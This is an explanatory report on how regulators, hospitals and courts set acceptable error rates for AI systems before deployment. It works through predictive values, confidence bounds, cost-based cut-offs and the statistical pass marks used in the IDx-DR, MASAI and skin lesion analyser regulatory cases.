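# How clinical and legal institutions decide acceptable AI error rates before deployment

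## What an error rate is and how one is judged acceptable

An AI system that reads medical scans, drafts clinical notes or answers legal questions will sometimes be wrong, so institutions have to decide how much error to accept. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a diagnostic device performs well enough to be sold. Hospitals choose how readily a warning system should interrupt a nurse, judges decide what machine-produced material to accept, and public buyers write accuracy terms into contracts. Each of these bodies has an error tolerance, which is the rate and kind of error it will accept from a system in a stated use. Some state their tolerance as a number, but others never do, so outsiders have to infer it from what they approve and punish.

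### Counting errors

Medicine supplies most of the vocabulary, and it carries over to law with little change. Many of these systems answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether a document is relevant to a lawsuit. A false negative is a true case that the system misses, and a false positive is a non-case that it flags. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives the standard measures calculated from counts of correct and incorrect answers. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system finds; lawyers who search documents call this recall. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the chance that a flagged case is a true case, and negative predictive value is the chance that an unflagged case is a non-case. A patient holding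 a test result mostly wants to know the predictive value, which depends heavily on prevalence, or how common the condition is among the people tested.

Suppose doctors use a device with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% on 10,000 people in a specialist clinic, where 30% have the disease, and on another 10,000 in general screening, where 1% do.

| | Clinic (30% ill) | Screening (1% ill) |
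|---|---|---|
| True cases found | 2,700 | 90 |
| True cases missed | 300 | 10 |
| Non-cases flagged | 350 | 495 |
| Non-cases left alone | 6,650 | 9,405 |
| Chance that a positive answer is right | 2,700 / 3,050 = 89% | 90 / 585 = 15% |
| Chance that a negative answer is right | 6,650 / 6,950 = 96% | 9,405 / 9,415 = 99.9% |

The device is the same in both columns. When it flags someone, it is right almost nine times in ten in the clinic but less than one time in six in screening. Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, does not help here, because the device scores about 95% in screening, while a useless device that answered "no" to everybody would score 99%.

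These calculations require knowing who actually has the condition. The FDA uses the term "reference standard" for the best available method of establishing this. Where no such method exists, a manufacturer can only compare its device with another fallible method, and the FDA asks it to report "agreement" instead of sensitivity. In an example from the FDA's guidance, a new test and an older method give the same result for 211 of 220 people (95.9%), but both are wrong for 7 of those 211. The new test is positive for 40 of the 44 people whom the older method calls positive (90.9%), but for only 44 of the 51 who actually have the condition (86%).

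The same caution applies to an agreement rate in AI oversight, meaning the share of a system's decisions that a human reviewer endorses. A high rate alone does not show that the system is reliable. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on measuring legal AI tools, notes that a high acceptance rate may come from a reliable tool or from a lenient reviewer.

### What a clean record proves

Any measured rate depends on which sample was tested. The 90.9% in the FDA's example comes from testing 44 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 78.8% to 96.4%. The confidence bound is the pessimistic end of such an interval, the worst error rate still compatible with the test results at a stated level of confidence. An institution that judges a device by this bound will reject one that performed well on average but was tested on too few patients, which matters a good deal when regulators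 and manufacturers set the pass mark for a clinical trial.

Even a test with no errors does not show that the true error rate is zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) makes this point to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or no complications. It passes on a formula, usually known as the rule of three, for how high the true rate could still be. After n cases without an event, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n, provided n is above 30 or so.

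If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases in a row without an error is (1 − p)^n. If we rule out every p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time, the largest remaining p satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Three hundred cases without an error are therefore consistent with an error rate of up to 1%, and showing a rate below one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 error-free cases.

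The cases have to be independent, so 300 photographs of 30 patients' moles do not count as 300 trials. For sensitivity, n includes only people who have the condition, so at a prevalence of 1%, a developer would have to screen about 30,000 people to find 300. The formula accounts only for random sampling error. If the test patients differ from the people who will use the device, the estimate is biased. The FDA guidance stresses that adding more subjects of the same sort does not reduce this bias.

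### From costs to a cut-off

Many systems produce a probability, and someone else picks the cut-off above which to act. A lower cut-off catches more true cases but also flags more non-cases. The right cut-off depends on the consequences of missing a true case and of flagging a non-case.

Let p be the probability that this is a true case, C_FN the cost of missing a true case and C_FP the cost of acting on a non-case. Suppose for simplicity that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Holding back is a mistake with probability p, and its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

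p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses the example of prostate biopsy. A doctor who thinks that missing a high-grade cancer is nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy should use a risk cut-off of 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, which means doing up to ten biopsies to find one such cancer. The ratio can reasonably vary from patient to patient, since a father of young children may fear the cancer more and an elderly man may fear the procedure more. It also varies with the intervention. Vickers and his co-authors think nobody could sensibly demand a risk above 20% before accepting a prostate biopsy, but they find a cut-off of 2 or 3% plausible for skin biopsies, which are much safer.

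The same inequality applies in criminal trials, but there the false positive is the worse error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes a school of thought that treats standards of proof as probability cut-offs. If convicting an innocent person is nine times worse than acquitting a guilty one, the cut-off for conviction is 0.9. If the two errors are equally bad, as they may be in a civil case, the cut-off is 0.5. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) defends the idea that judges should minimise expected "justice costs" in this way.

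The formula works only if the probabilities are accurate. A model whose outputs are all ten times too low still ranks patients well, but a man at 40% risk will be told that his risk is 4% and go home. Even with accurate probabilities, a cut-off of 0.9 does not guarantee one false conviction for every nine false acquittals, because the actual ratio depends on the strength of the cases that reach the court.

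Lawyers and philosophers also doubt that a high probability is always enough. In one well-known puzzle, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard together, and nobody can tell who the hundredth was. Any given prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people are reluctant to convict him on that figure alone. Few would hesitate to send him for a biopsy on a 10% risk of disease. So a court may not accept an error rate that a hospital would.

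### Four choices behind a limit

Someone has to choose the costs in the formula, because statistics does not supply them. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure one must be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. *Who Is Accountable for Inductive Risk in AI?* (Silk, 2021) applies this argument to machine learning, drawing on work by Koray Karaca. A developer can train a model to treat all errors alike or to weigh some more heavily. The developer chooses the weights, and a hospital that later buys the model may never learn of them.

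*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) calls such decisions "techno-normative" because they are both technical choices and value judgements. Its running example is software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A developer who reports plain accuracy treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, even if unintentionally. A developer who weights the errors assumes that a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service can be compared on a single scale, which some ethicists reject.

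The paper's legal example is the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. Providers must list and justify their metrics, but in most cases they assess their own compliance. The paper expects the technical standards now in preparation to settle procedure but not the value judgements. It also concludes that uniform thresholds cannot work, which seems right for a law that covers both policing software and MRI scanners, but less obviously so for a regulator dealing with one type of device.

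Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues follow the order of the developer's work, from selecting metrics to setting a threshold. To compare institutions, it is more useful to ask which error counts, who or what the system is compared with, what the denominator is, and whether the limit applies before use or after harm.

Which errors count depends on how the output will be used, as well as on the choice between misses and false alarms. *From Process to Evidence* gives the example of fabricated citations, for which a lawyer may set one limit in an early research memo and another in a brief that goes to a court. Even for a single use, reviewers have to agree on what an error is. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial AI scribes, programs that turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note. They generated 565 notes from 142 consultations and had two AI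 models try to refute every suspected error. On that strict standard, 31.3% of notes contained at least one verified failure, such as a physical examination recorded for a telephone call. When they rechecked a fifth of the notes and told the reviewing model to be lenient about what it accepted as an error, the share of suspected errors it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes had a failure, depending on the standard, so a contract that capped a scribe's "error rate" without defining an error would mean very little.

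The comparator is the person, device or current practice against which an institution judges the system's errors. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison by Palm and colleagues, written by a vendor's own staff, in which reviewers found hallucinations (invented content) in 31% of AI-drafted notes and 20% of physician-written notes. The physicians' rate makes the AI's rate look less disqualifying. An institution that chooses a human comparator must also decide whether to use the average practitioner or the best one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the answer depends on the software's job. Software that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-up should, in their view, outperform dermatologists, while software that only supplements a general practitioner's examination could perform less well and still be useful. If the system does something nobody did before, there is no comparator,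 and the institution has to judge the harm directly.

The choice of denominator can change a correctly reported error rate a hundredfold. In the screening column above, the device misses ten people, which is 10% of the people who are ill and 0.1% of the people tested. Studies of AI scribes have the same problem. Asgari and colleagues, in another vendor-affiliated study that Fox and colleagues cite, found hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences. That may be close to the rate of one note in three, though it looks much lower. If errors fell independently, a note of 30 sentences would contain at least one about 36% of the time.

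An error limit that applies before use requires someone to measure the error rate, with all the difficulties described so far, whereas enforcement after harm does not. A judge who finds an invented case in a brief can sanction the lawyer without knowing how often the software invents cases, and courts have largely dealt with the problem this way.

### How US law sorts medical devices

Medical device regulation is the most developed system of limits before use, and the American version recurs in the cases. The FDA's *Regulatory Controls* sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as manual toothbrushes, need only meet general controls like registering and reporting adverse events. Class II devices must also meet special controls. The FDA sets these for each type of device, and they can include performance standards or data from testing before sale. Class III devices sustain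 life or could pose an unreasonable risk of injury.

There are three main routes to market:

- Premarket approval is the route for Class III, and the manufacturer has to develop clinical evidence.
- A 510(k) notification, the usual route for Class II, requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate.
- De Novo classification is for a new type of device with no predicate. The law puts every such device in Class III automatically, regardless of its risk, and a successful De Novo request moves it down to Class I or II.

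The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* explains that a device authorised through De Novo can serve as the predicate for later ones. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 authorised AI-enabled devices, most of which came through 510(k). The formal comparator for most medical AI on the American market was therefore an earlier device, not a doctor, and the level of error the FDA accepted in the first device of a type has shaped what it asks of later ones.

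The scheme is harder to apply to generative AI, which writes free text instead of answering yes or no. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service could find no generative AI device that the FDA had authorised. In August the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper in which it asked how it should assess the risk of such devices and monitor them once on sale. According to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a response from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, the FDA proposes in that paper to sort the devices by how independently they act and how consequential a wrong output would be.

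## Eye and breast screening: setting the pass mark for a clinical trial

A trial of a device that answers yes or no can compare its error rate with a fixed number or with the error rate of current practice. The trial of IDx-DR, an American system that checks people with diabetes for eye disease, used fixed numbers. The Swedish MASAI trial compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the usual reading by two radiologists. Both systems passed, but a casual reader would mistake a different number for the pass mark in each trial.

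### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy, a form of damage to the retina, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Doctors can treat it if they catch it early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. The company IDx built a system to screen for it in ordinary primary care clinics. A staff member photographs each eye twice, and within seconds the software reports whether it has detected "more than mild" retinopathy. If it has, the patient should see an eye specialist; if not, the patient should come back in a year. The software can also reject the photographs as too poor to use. The system is autonomous, meaning that no clinician has to look at the images.

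*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed an eye before took the pictures for the software after four hours of training. A certified photographer then took a second set of pictures of each patient, using a camera that covered more than twice as much of the retina. Three expert readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the second set on an established severity scale without seeing the software's results, and the majority grade served as the reference standard.

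IDx paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a shareholder and director of the company. A developer that can adjust a cut-off after seeing the results can meet almost any target, so an outside contractor locked the software before the first patient arrived. The contractor also held the images and results in escrow until the data were final.

These conditions made the test much harder. An almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the difference to the wider reference photographs, the novice operators and a less selected group of patients. A pass mark of 85% or 90% therefore means little unless the test conditions are also specified.

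### The rate the trial had to rule out

A performance goal is a pass mark, set before a study, that a device's measured performance must beat. According to the paper's abstract, IDx-DR "exceeded all pre-specified superiority endpoints", with a sensitivity of 87.2% against an endpoint of 85% and a specificity of 90.7% against 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the results are compatible with a true sensitivity of 82%, which is below the endpoint.

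The paper's statistical section gives a different pair of numbers. The trial had to rule out the null hypotheses of 75% sensitivity and 77.5% specificity. The figures of 85% and 82.5% were the alternative hypotheses, the performance the planners assumed when calculating how many patients they needed.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Rate named as the endpoint | 85% | 82.5% |
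| Patients counted | 198 with the disease | 621 without it |
| Observed rate needed to pass (approximate) | 81% | 81% |
| Reported result | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8–91.2% | 88.3–92.7% |

The test allowed a 2.5% chance of passing a device whose true rate was only equal to the null value. This meant the lower confidence bound had to be above 75% for sensitivity and above 77.5% for specificity. The trial succeeded only if both measures passed, so the company could not offset too many false alarms with high sensitivity, for example by having the software flag every patient.

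The observed sensitivity needed to pass depends on the number of patients. If the true sensitivity were 75%, the software would on average find 148.5 of 198 people with the disease, with a standard deviation of √(198 × 0.75 × 0.25), or about 6.1. Adding 1.96 standard deviations gives 160.4, so the software had to find roughly 161 people, or 81%. It found 173, so it could have missed about 12 more and still passed. If the trial had needed to rule out a sensitivity of 85%, the software would have had to find about 179 people, or 90%, and IDx-DR would have failed.

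The 85% may still have mattered to the regulator. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a consultancy's copy of the FDA's decision summary, lists 85% and 82.5% as "performance thresholds" but doesn't mention 75%. If the FDA wanted an observed sensitivity above 85%, the software had to find at least 169 people. A device that found 165 would then have passed its hypothesis test but missed the FDA's threshold, and neither document shows what would have happened next.

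The company's researchers designed the study with advice from the FDA on endpoints and statistics. Both documents attribute the figures to "anticipated enrollment numbers" as well as regulatory requirements. The planners needed about 150 people with the disease and nearly 700 without it. A smaller group produces a wider confidence interval, and they left a gap of ten points between the two sensitivity figures but only five between the two specificity figures. A device could therefore pass if it missed 25% of cases but not if it wrongly flagged 25% of healthy patients, although a missed case is the worse error here. It is hard to think of a clinical reason for this, and the difficulty of recruiting patients seems to have set part of the error tolerance.

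The main result also leaves out 73 of the 892 people who completed the trial. For 40 of them, the reading centre had no complete grading. Abràmoff and colleagues ran a worst-case analysis in which each of these 40 gradings contradicted the software, and sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%. They point out that this interval still excludes 75%, but it looks rather narrow. A sensitivity of 80.7% with 173 cases found implies about 214 people with the disease, and an ordinary binomial interval for a group of that size starts at about 75%, so the software probably passed this check only narrowly. The FDA's summary gives the same percentages but says the analysis assumed that 35 ungraded people all had the disease.

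The software rejected the photographs of the other 33 people, ten of whom had the disease. Leaving them out of the sensitivity figure is easier to defend, because the device's label has instructions for clinics to retest or refer anyone who gets no result.

### Whether 87% was good enough

The FDA justified its decision by the consequences of each type of error. A false positive sends a patient to an eye examination that guidelines recommend every year anyway. A false negative delays treatment, but retinopathy usually progresses slowly, and the FDA expected later screening to give more chances to find it.

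The trial partly supports this reasoning, because most of the people the software missed had milder disease. It flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. When the readers also counted swelling that only a retinal scan revealed, the software found 47 of 51.

A patient whom the software misses this year will probably be missed again next year, unless the disease has become more visible, and this weakens the argument from repeat screening. In a separate study for the FDA, IDx put 24 people through the imaging process ten times each, and 23 of them got the same result every time. Two rounds of screening at 87% sensitivity would therefore probably catch less than the roughly 98% of cases expected if misses were random.

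Abràmoff and colleagues compare the software with doctors. In older studies that used the same severity scale, ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. These figures are only loosely comparable with the software's 87%, because none of those doctors examined the trial's patients and one of the studies dates from 1993. The wide range also suggests that the results depended heavily on who was examined and how. The paper does not give the doctors' specificity, and some of them may have referred fewer healthy people. An ophthalmologist can also notice other diseases. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. The software was not designed to look for this and flagged only five of them.

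For many patients, it is fairer to compare the software with no examination at all. Suppose that 100 people have the disease and half of them see a specialist. Even a perfect specialist would find only 50 cases, while software in the primary care clinic could find about 87 if everyone used it. This argument depends on patients following up their referrals, and on negative results not persuading others to skip the specialist. The formal test did not compare the software with doctors.

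### How the tolerance carries forward

The FDA authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo route in April 2018, its first authorisation of an autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. The decision created a new device type, retinal diagnostic software, and later devices of this type can use IDx-DR as their predicate. The special controls for this type require manufacturers to report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values with confidence intervals. Unlike the rule for skin cancer devices, which sets a 90% minimum, they set no minimum, so neither 75% nor 85% became law.

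The clearance of version 2.3 in June 2022, under the number K213037, shows how this works. The company, by then called Digital Diagnostics, had replaced the part of the software that judges image quality. It recruited no new patients for the accuracy test and ran the new version on photographs from the 2017 trial. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, a copy of the FDA's clearance summary, has the results:

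| | Version 2.0 | Version 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who got a usable result | 819 of 850 (96.4%) | 809 of 850 (95.2%) |
| Sensitivity among people with a result | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 171 of 195 (87.7%) |
| Sensitivity if every missing result counts as an error | 173 of 203 (85.2%) | 171 of 203 (84.2%) |

The new version found two fewer people with the disease, but its reported sensitivity went up because three people with the disease got no result and dropped out of the denominator. This may not have harmed anyone, since clinics should refer patients who get no result. The new version also accepted slightly more photographs at the first attempt. All these differences could be due to chance, and the FDA found the versions substantially equivalent. Its summary gives no numerical limit on how much worse the new version was allowed to be.

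IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, counts 1,553 devices with a 510(k) number on the FDA's list of AI devices, or 96.2% of the entries. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, a study of devices authorised in 2024, found that 137 of the 141 predicates had also gone through 510(k). *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) traced more than a third of the AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 back through their predicates to devices that used no AI.

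Small losses could accumulate along such a chain. If each version can be one percentage point less sensitive than the last and still count as equivalent, five successive versions could lower sensitivity from 85% to 80% without any single comparison looking alarming. A test on about 200 people with the disease cannot reliably detect a one-point loss. Statisticians call this gradual decline "biocreep" when it happens across a series of drug trials.

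There is no sign that this has happened to IDx-DR. The company compared version 2.3 with the results of version 2.0, which was used in the original trial, so the starting point had not moved. Developers also usually change software to improve it. Still, a chain of comparisons protects patients better if each new version has to match both the first device and the most recent version. Reusing the same test photographs also has a drawback, because a developer can gradually fit the software to them.

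### The MASAI margin

A trial like the one for IDx-DR would be difficult in breast screening. Only about five or six women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening detects, and nobody takes biopsies from women whose mammograms look normal. Missed cancers are found only when they cause symptoms or show up later. Researchers therefore count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. These tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Some were visible on the earlier mammogram, while others grew afterwards.

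In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the alternative tested in the MASAI trial. A commercial AI system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the scores and, on riskier examinations, marks around suspicious areas. They decided whether to recall a woman for further tests. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading.

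The main question in MASAI was whether AI-supported reading would lead to more interval cancers. A non-inferiority margin is how much worse than the comparator a system may be and still pass. MASAI's margin was 20%, so the AI group could have at most 20% more interval cancers than the control group. Lång and her colleague Aldana Rosso designed the trial with input from two other researchers. Sweden's ethics authority approved the study, and the funders had no role in its design. Lång and colleagues give only one reason for choosing 20%, "the interplay of screen-reading workload and the number of interval cancers".

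They were therefore willing to accept some additional late diagnoses to save radiologists' time. They do not say how many they would accept for a given saving, but the trial's eventual figures imply a ratio. The control group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so 20% more would be about 0.35 per 1,000. AI-supported reading saved about 920 readings per 1,000 women, so the margin allowed up to one extra interval cancer for every 2,600 readings saved. That is about 52 hours of work at the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume.

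This was the largest loss the margin allowed, and nobody expected one that large. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, and 52 hours of their time could help other patients. Even so, the choice of margin is a value judgement of the kind that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe, and another group might have chosen 10%.

Interval cancers take two years to appear, so the researchers also set a limit they could check earlier. After 80,000 women had joined, they checked how many cancers screening had found in each group. They expected about five per 1,000 with double reading and could have halted the trial if the AI group's rate had fallen to three. It was 6.1, and they concluded that the procedure was "safe". Because the limit was 40% below the expected rate, a moderate decline would not have triggered it.

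### What the Swedish trial found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for all the women in the trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
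|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the 1.20 limit, so AI-supported reading passed, though it would have failed with a margin of 15%. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI support.

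The test was also harder to pass than "up to 20% worse" suggests. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. With so few events, the upper end of the confidence interval is about 1.35 times the observed ratio. For the upper end to fall below 1.20, the observed ratio had to be below 1.20 / 1.35, or about 0.89. The AI group therefore needed about 11% fewer interval cancers than the control group for the trial to show that AI screening was not 20% worse. If the two methods had been equally good, a trial with this many interval cancers would have passed only about one time in five. Lång and colleagues had planned for at least an 80% chance of passing, so they presumably expected either more interval cancers or a real improvement from the AI.

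Passing does not mean that AI reduced interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) presented the result as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, correctly says the reduction was not statistically significant.

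The evidence that AI-supported screening found more cancers than double reading (338 against 262) is much stronger. The AI group had 83 more recalls, but the additional cancers account for 76 of those, so false positives hardly changed.

Some cancers would never have caused trouble in a woman's lifetime, so detecting more of them is not always better. The trial calculated sensitivity as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Sensitivity was 73.8% in the control group and 80.5% in the AI group. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 338 / 431, or 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, which would raise sensitivity even if all the extra cancers were harmless. Hernström and colleagues have some evidence that they were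 not. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. It will take longer to establish whether finding them earlier saves lives.

### A fixed mark or a margin

A fixed performance goal suits a condition that is fairly common and that experts can check for in every participant straight away. The IDx-DR trial needed 900 patients and seven months of recruitment. Such a trial measures absolute accuracy, which buyers can compare across devices tested in similar ways. It does not by itself show whether patients would be better off with the device than under current practice.

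MASAI provides more direct evidence on that question because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support. It tested the whole procedure, including how radiologists responded to the risk scores, so the result does not show how Transpara would perform without a radiologist, and it may not apply to less experienced radiologists. All the mammograms were read at one centre and taken with one make of machine. *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases* (Pickover, 2026) reports on two British trials, one of which found that AI could raise detection by 10.4%.

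A non-inferiority margin is also set relative to the comparator, so a system can pass by being no worse than a poor service. Double reading by radiologists in Sweden is not a poor service, but its sensitivity of 73.8% would have failed the 75% threshold that IDx-DR had to exceed in eye screening. The two percentages measure different things, since some interval cancers could not have been seen at screening.

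The Swedish design is also slow. The first women joined in April 2021, and the interval cancer results appeared in January 2026, when a newer version of Transpara was already available. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the two versions on past Norwegian screening examinations. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% with the older one. For interval cancers, which MASAI set out to limit, the share was 44.5% with the newer version and 45.0% with the older. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms to test later versions, much as Digital Diagnostics did with its eye photographs. Those tests will show how the software's scores change, but not how radiologists would act on them.

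## Skin cancer devices: a minimum sensitivity written into US regulation

The pass marks in the IDx-DR trial did not bind later manufacturers, but for skin cancer devices the FDA has written a minimum into the regulation. Software that helps dermatologists assess suspicious moles must detect at least 90% of the most dangerous lesions, unless the manufacturer can justify a lower figure. In July 2022, the FDA showed outside advisers this minimum sensitivity along with a minimum specificity. The final rule of March 2026 includes only the sensitivity minimum.

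### A panel reluctant to name a number

A skin lesion analyser uses photographs, light or a weak electrical current to estimate whether a mole or other spot is cancerous. By 2022 the FDA had approved two of them, MelaFind and Nevisense, both in Class III. Dermatologists could use them when deciding whether to biopsy a lesion (remove tissue to examine under a microscope). Other companies hoped to sell similar products to family doctors or the public, so the FDA called a two-day meeting of its advisory panel on surgical devices.

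FDA staff's slides from the first day, which open with Chen and Bai's *Introduction and Panel Overview* (2022), give a "potential performance goal" for melanoma of at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. For basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma, two far more common skin cancers that seldom kill, both figures are 80%. The sensitivity goal is higher for melanoma because delay can be fatal. Five-year survival is 99% if doctors catch it before it spreads, and 32% once it has reached distant parts of the body.

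The FDA asked whether it should require all devices to meet such figures, compare each device with doctors, or check that doctors did better with the device's help. The FDA's transcript, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices Panel* (2022), shows that most speakers preferred a comparison. Veronica Rotemberg, a dermatologist, thought absolute figures would not be enough and wanted studies in the setting where people would use the device. Steven Skates, a biostatistician, wanted sensitivity to rise whenever a doctor used the device. He suggested deciding how far specificity could fall in exchange by looking at how dermatologists had traded missed cancers against false alarms in the MelaFind and Nevisense trials, and holding every other device to the same ratio. Unlike a cost-based cut-off, which starts from the relative harm of the two errors, this method infers that harm from what specialists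 already do, so it assumes that they have the balance right.

Murad Alam, another dermatologist, suggested at least 95% sensitivity and 80 to 90% specificity for apps that people would use without a doctor, though he conceded that such benchmarks were arbitrary. His colleague Paula Bourelly gave the best reason for being stricter with these apps, which is that someone wrongly told that a mole is harmless will probably never see a dermatologist. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary General and Plastic Surgery Devices Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022), the panel concluded that thresholds should be higher for standalone devices than for aids to doctors. But it endorsed no figures, and The Hospitalist (2022) quoted the chairman as saying that nobody seemed comfortable "preordaining" them.

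On the second day the panel discussed moving the two approved devices from Class III to Class II, which would let later devices reach the market through 510(k). The panel took no vote. In its summary of that day, the FDA wrote that "some" members thought there was enough evidence to write special controls and "others" did not, but in the final order it acknowledged that most did not.

Nevisense's manufacturer also argued for keeping Class III. It had already gone through the harder route and stood to gain if competitors had to do the same. The National Center for Health Research, which had no such stake, also opposed the change, arguing that nothing guaranteed devices cleared through 510(k) would be as accurate as the existing ones.

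### What the FDA put in the rule

The FDA went ahead anyway and published its final order, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices*, in the Federal Register on March 25, 2026. The special controls it had originally proposed, set out in its briefing for the panel (FDA, 2022), contained no numerical limit.

| | FDA slides, July 2022 | Final rule, March 2026 |
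|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, melanoma | At least 90% | At least 90% for "lesions with high metastatic potential", or a clinical justification for less |
| Specificity, melanoma | At least 70% | No number; the manufacturer must justify the result clinically |
| Basal and squamous cell carcinoma | At least 80% on both measures | No separate numbers |
| Doctors using the device | One of several options for discussion | Must be more accurate than doctors without it |
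| Evidence after sale | Not on the slide | Surveillance study, unless the FDA waives it |

Metastatic potential is the likelihood that a cancer will spread. The order gives melanoma as an example but does not list the other lesions that qualify.

The 90% minimum was the FDA's own figure, although the agency attributes it to feedback from the panel, which had worried about missed cancers. It is close to what a careful human examiner achieves. The 2022 slides cite a review in which examiners detected 76% of melanomas with the naked eye and 92% with a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier.

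A 70% minimum for specificity would have excluded both of the devices that the FDA was reclassifying. In their main trials, MelaFind had a specificity of 10.6% and Nevisense 34.4%. A fixed minimum would also have been easy to manipulate, because specificity depends heavily on which benign lesions are tested. During development of a later device, DermaSensor, the software correctly gave a negative result for 20.6% of the benign lesions that doctors had chosen to biopsy, but for an estimated 33.0% of those that doctors had picked out and not biopsied. A manufacturer could therefore raise its specificity by adding moles that nobody would worry about. The rule guards against this by requiring representative users, such as dermatologists, to select the lesions, and the manufacturer to justify its choice of benign lesions that look malignant. But a manufacturer could inflate sensitivity in the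 same way, by adding obvious melanomas, so the different treatment of the two errors must rest mainly on the FDA's view that a missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

A manufacturer can also justify a sensitivity below 90% by offering "an alternative clinical consideration", and the order gives no example of one that would be accepted. The rule doesn't specify whether a measured 90% is enough or whether the test must rule out anything lower. One commenter had asked for a lower confidence bound above 90%. If a measured 90% is enough, a device tested on 50 melanomas has to find 45, and a device with a true sensitivity of 85% would do that about one time in five. If the lower end of a 95% confidence interval has to be above 90%, the device must find all 50. With 200 melanomas, it would have to find 180 under the first reading and 189 under the second.

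The FDA never answered this commenter directly. It agreed with other comments that performance goals should be "reasonable and achievable". That may be why it didn't answer, because a manufacturer would need many melanomas to meet the stricter version. The rule does require manufacturers to print confidence intervals in the labelling, so a hospital can check how much evidence supports a reported 90%.

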